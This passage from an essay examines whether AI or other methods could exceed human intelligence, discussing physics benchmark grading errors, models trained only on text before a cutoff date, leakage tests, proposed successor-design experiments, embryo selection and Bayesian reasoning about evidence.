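The index has no mark for human level, so someone would first have to test skilled people on the same tasks. It also depends on its benchmarks, and flaws in those can cap the scores. In 2026 researchers at Yale University and elsewhere re-graded six physics tests on which leading models had scored as low as 30 percent. They examined 250 answers that had been marked wrong and found that only 12 were real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* The others came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or graders who rejected correct work.

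One model had scored about 32 percent on a physics test called CritPt. After an audit in which researchers removed some of the problems, it solved 94 percent of the remaining 54 within four attempts. The removals mean the two scores aren't directly comparable, but anyone who had taken the original score as a sign that models were reaching a limit in physics would have been mistaken.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

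Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would regard success as a sign of true artificial general intelligence. Elon Musk replied that the test demands far more than ordinary human intelligence, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Musk has a point, since almost no physicist alive in 1911 would have passed, so failure wouldn't show that machines are less intelligent than most people.

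A success would refute the claim that people can make only things less capable than themselves, at least in physics. But the machine would only have matched Einstein, so it could still be true that people can at best make their equals. To refute that, a model would have to find something that took people much longer to find, or that they haven't found.

The writer Adam Mastroianni expects such models to fail. If people in ancient Greece had trained an AI on everything they knew and asked it how to land on the moon, he argues, it would have told them that the moon is a god. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes him and agrees that language models can't write about breakthroughs that haven't happened yet. Several groups have begun to build models that could test this prediction.

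The earliest were hobby projects. Hayk Grigorian, a student at Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania, trained TimeCapsuleLLM on 90 gigabytes of text published in London between 1800 and 1875. It could recall a political protest from 1834, but often wrote nonsense.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a much larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing such models on inventions from soon afterwards, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but they don't report that talkie rediscovered any of them.

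They tested whether models of this kind could learn to program, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. The models saw a few example programs in Python and had 100 attempts at each new problem, but solved only very simple ones. In the best example, talkie received a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did better, but progress was slow, and models trained on the web did far better.

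Bad scans may account for some of the models' weakness. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from ordinary scanning software was only 30 percent as efficient as training on the same texts typed out by people. So talkie's failures would be poor evidence about what a model trained on clean data could do.

Successes are hard to interpret too, because information from after the cutoff can leak into the training data. Talkie's output includes the fact that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and some information about the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably from old books with modern introductions or wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For each event, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to a description of it and ask the model a question about it.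 A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. The historical models they tested did assign lower probabilities to descriptions of later events, although the drop began slightly before the cutoff.

Later knowledge can leak into a model through the choice of training tasks as well as through the text. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained first on writing from before 1900 and then, by trial and reward, on experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It reached 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But its developer chose those experiments knowing they would turn out to matter. Physicists in 1900 didn't know that, so the choice gave the model part of the answer.

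*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses a present-day model instead of building a historical one, and describes famous discoveries to it as puzzles without technical terms. This takes less work, but the model was trained on text about the discoveries and may recognise them even when they are reworded.

The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports the argument of Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind that language models will fail for a deeper reason. AI systems learn by reducing the difference between their predictions and what happens. When Einstein began his work on gravity, Newton's theory predicted almost everything correctly. The main exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had suggested that a hidden planet was causing it. A system that learned only from errors would have added the planet and kept the theory.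 In Zahavy's view, Einstein got further by imagining what a falling person would feel. He thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but could not have come up with them.

But Einstein also had a conflict between theories to work on. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity nothing travels faster than light. A system that checked its theories against one another could have noticed this conflict without new data. Zahavy thinks systems that can simulate the physical world might do better, and if he is right, the obstacle applies to language models rather than to machines in general.

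His argument also implies that the 1911 cutoff is too late. Einstein published his key assumption, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could read it. The model could then pass Hassabis's test without making the leap that Zahavy considers impossible. A fairer test of that leap would use a model trained only on material up to 1906.

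Physicists give most weight to predictions of things that nobody has observed yet. As Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains, general relativity accounted for Mercury's drift of 43 arcseconds per century, which astronomers already knew. The theory's prediction that the sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount was more impressive, because nobody had measured the bending until the eclipse of 1919.

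Such a test of AI may already be under way. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal about quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of combining Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. He had worked on it extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the proposal reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and agrees with Einstein's equations at low energies. Any good theory must match these results, so they don't yet distinguish this one from its rivals. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim has pointed out problems that he attributes to the AI, and Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Even if the proposal is right, it will be hard to tell how much of it came from the AI.

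### Successors designed without people

A more direct test would remove people from the design process. An AI system would design and train its successor, the successor would do the same, and people would only measure the results, using tests that none of the systems had seen. The systems would need access to data and experiments, since a model trained only on its own output gets worse even if there is no ceiling. Computing power should stay fixed, because otherwise gains from larger models could look like gains from better designs.

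Nobody has published a test like this over several generations. When someone does, it will be easy to mistake shrinking gains for a ceiling. If each gain is half the last, the total improvement levels off even without any barrier, at about 21 percent if the first gain is 10 percent and about 46 percent if it is 20 percent.

Running the test from several starting points can show whether gains are shrinking for ordinary reasons or because there is a ceiling at human level. If there is a ceiling, very different series should all stop at about the same place. Otherwise, where a series ends will depend on where it began and how the systems work.

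### Other routes to greater intelligence

The same reasoning applies to methods other than AI training, such as whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Researchers published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons in 2024, but there is still no generally accepted complete emulation of even the worm. This route has stalled far below human level for reasons specific to it, such as the difficulty of measuring how strongly each synapse acts, so it provides no evidence about a ceiling at human level.

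Genetic enhancement would be a more informative test because it starts at human level. One method is to select embryos by genetic variants associated with test scores. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic knowledge of the time. Choosing from more embryos has diminishing returns. If the trait follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is expected to be only about 1.6 times as far above average as the best of ten, and the best of 1,000 about 2.1 times as far.

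Selection is far more powerful when it is repeated over many generations. In one comparison, chickens from a 1957 breed weighed 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks, while chickens from a 2005 commercial breed weighed 4.2 kilograms on the same feed, far outside the original range. Intelligence might not respond the same way, and there are strong ethical reasons not to test this. But someone who believes in a law-like ceiling has to hold that repeated selection, too, would stop at the level of the most intelligent people who have lived.

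### How far one result should change an opinion

Some results should change people's minds much more than others. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds of a hypothesis after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that nothing people build can match the best human scientists. Suppose a research group then trains a model on text from before 1907 and asks it for a theory of gravity. The numbers are illustrative.

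- If the claim is true, the model can appear to succeed only through a leak that nobody notices. Say the chance of this is 2 percent.
- If the claim is false, the model might still fail because the data are poor or the method is wrong. Say the chance that it succeeds, or appears to, is 22 percent.

If the model succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 2/22, or 1/11, so the odds of the claim change from 1:1 to 1:11 and its probability falls from 50 percent to about 8 percent. If the model fails, the ratio is 98/78, or about 1.26, and the probability rises only to 56 percent.

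The result depends heavily on how well the researchers prevent leaks. If an unnoticed leak would produce an apparent success 10 percent of the time, the probability of an apparent success becomes 10 percent if the claim is true and 28 percent if it is false. A success then lowers the probability of the claim only to 26 percent.

After five failures, the probability under the original numbers would be about 76 percent. But this assumes that the failures are independent, and they often aren't. If five models trained on the same badly scanned newspapers all failed, that would count more like one failure than five.

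Success in this test would be very weak evidence for or against a runaway, because people who expect one and people who don't would give similar odds of success.

### Claims that no result can refute

Someone can defend the claim of a ceiling against any result by changing what "complex" or "intelligent" means. Before Deep Blue, many people thought that playing chess well required real intelligence. Afterwards, people commonly said that chess was only calculation. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this habit by describing intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. TheMadFool similarly changed the test of complexity partway through the forum thread.

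Changing a definition can be reasonable. Deep Blue taught people that a machine can play superb chess while being able to do little else. But a person who changes the definition after every success gives each possible result the same probability whether or not there is a ceiling. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so nothing machines do can be evidence for or against the ceiling. To avoid this, a believer in the ceiling could name in advance a task they think no machine will ever perform, and agree to give up the claim if one does.

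Opponents of the ceiling can protect their view just as easily by answering every failure with "not yet". One clear success would refute the ceiling, but no number of failures can strictly refute the claim that machines will surpass people some day. Good's guess for when this would happen was 1978. Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil's date for the singularity is around 2045. If 2030 passes without a machine more intelligent than people, Vinge's forecast will have been wrong, and people who found it convincing should become somewhat less confident in the reasoning behind it. Opponents of the ceiling can make their view testable by saying how much computing power, data or time they think is needed, and how far their confidence should fall if that is not enough.

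"Not yet" is a more convincing reply to some claims of impossibility than to others. Nobody has travelled faster than light, but few physicists expect a better engine to change that, because a well-tested theory rules it out for every engine. Without such a theory about intelligence, a failed attempt to build something more intelligent than humans may only mean that the method was wrong.
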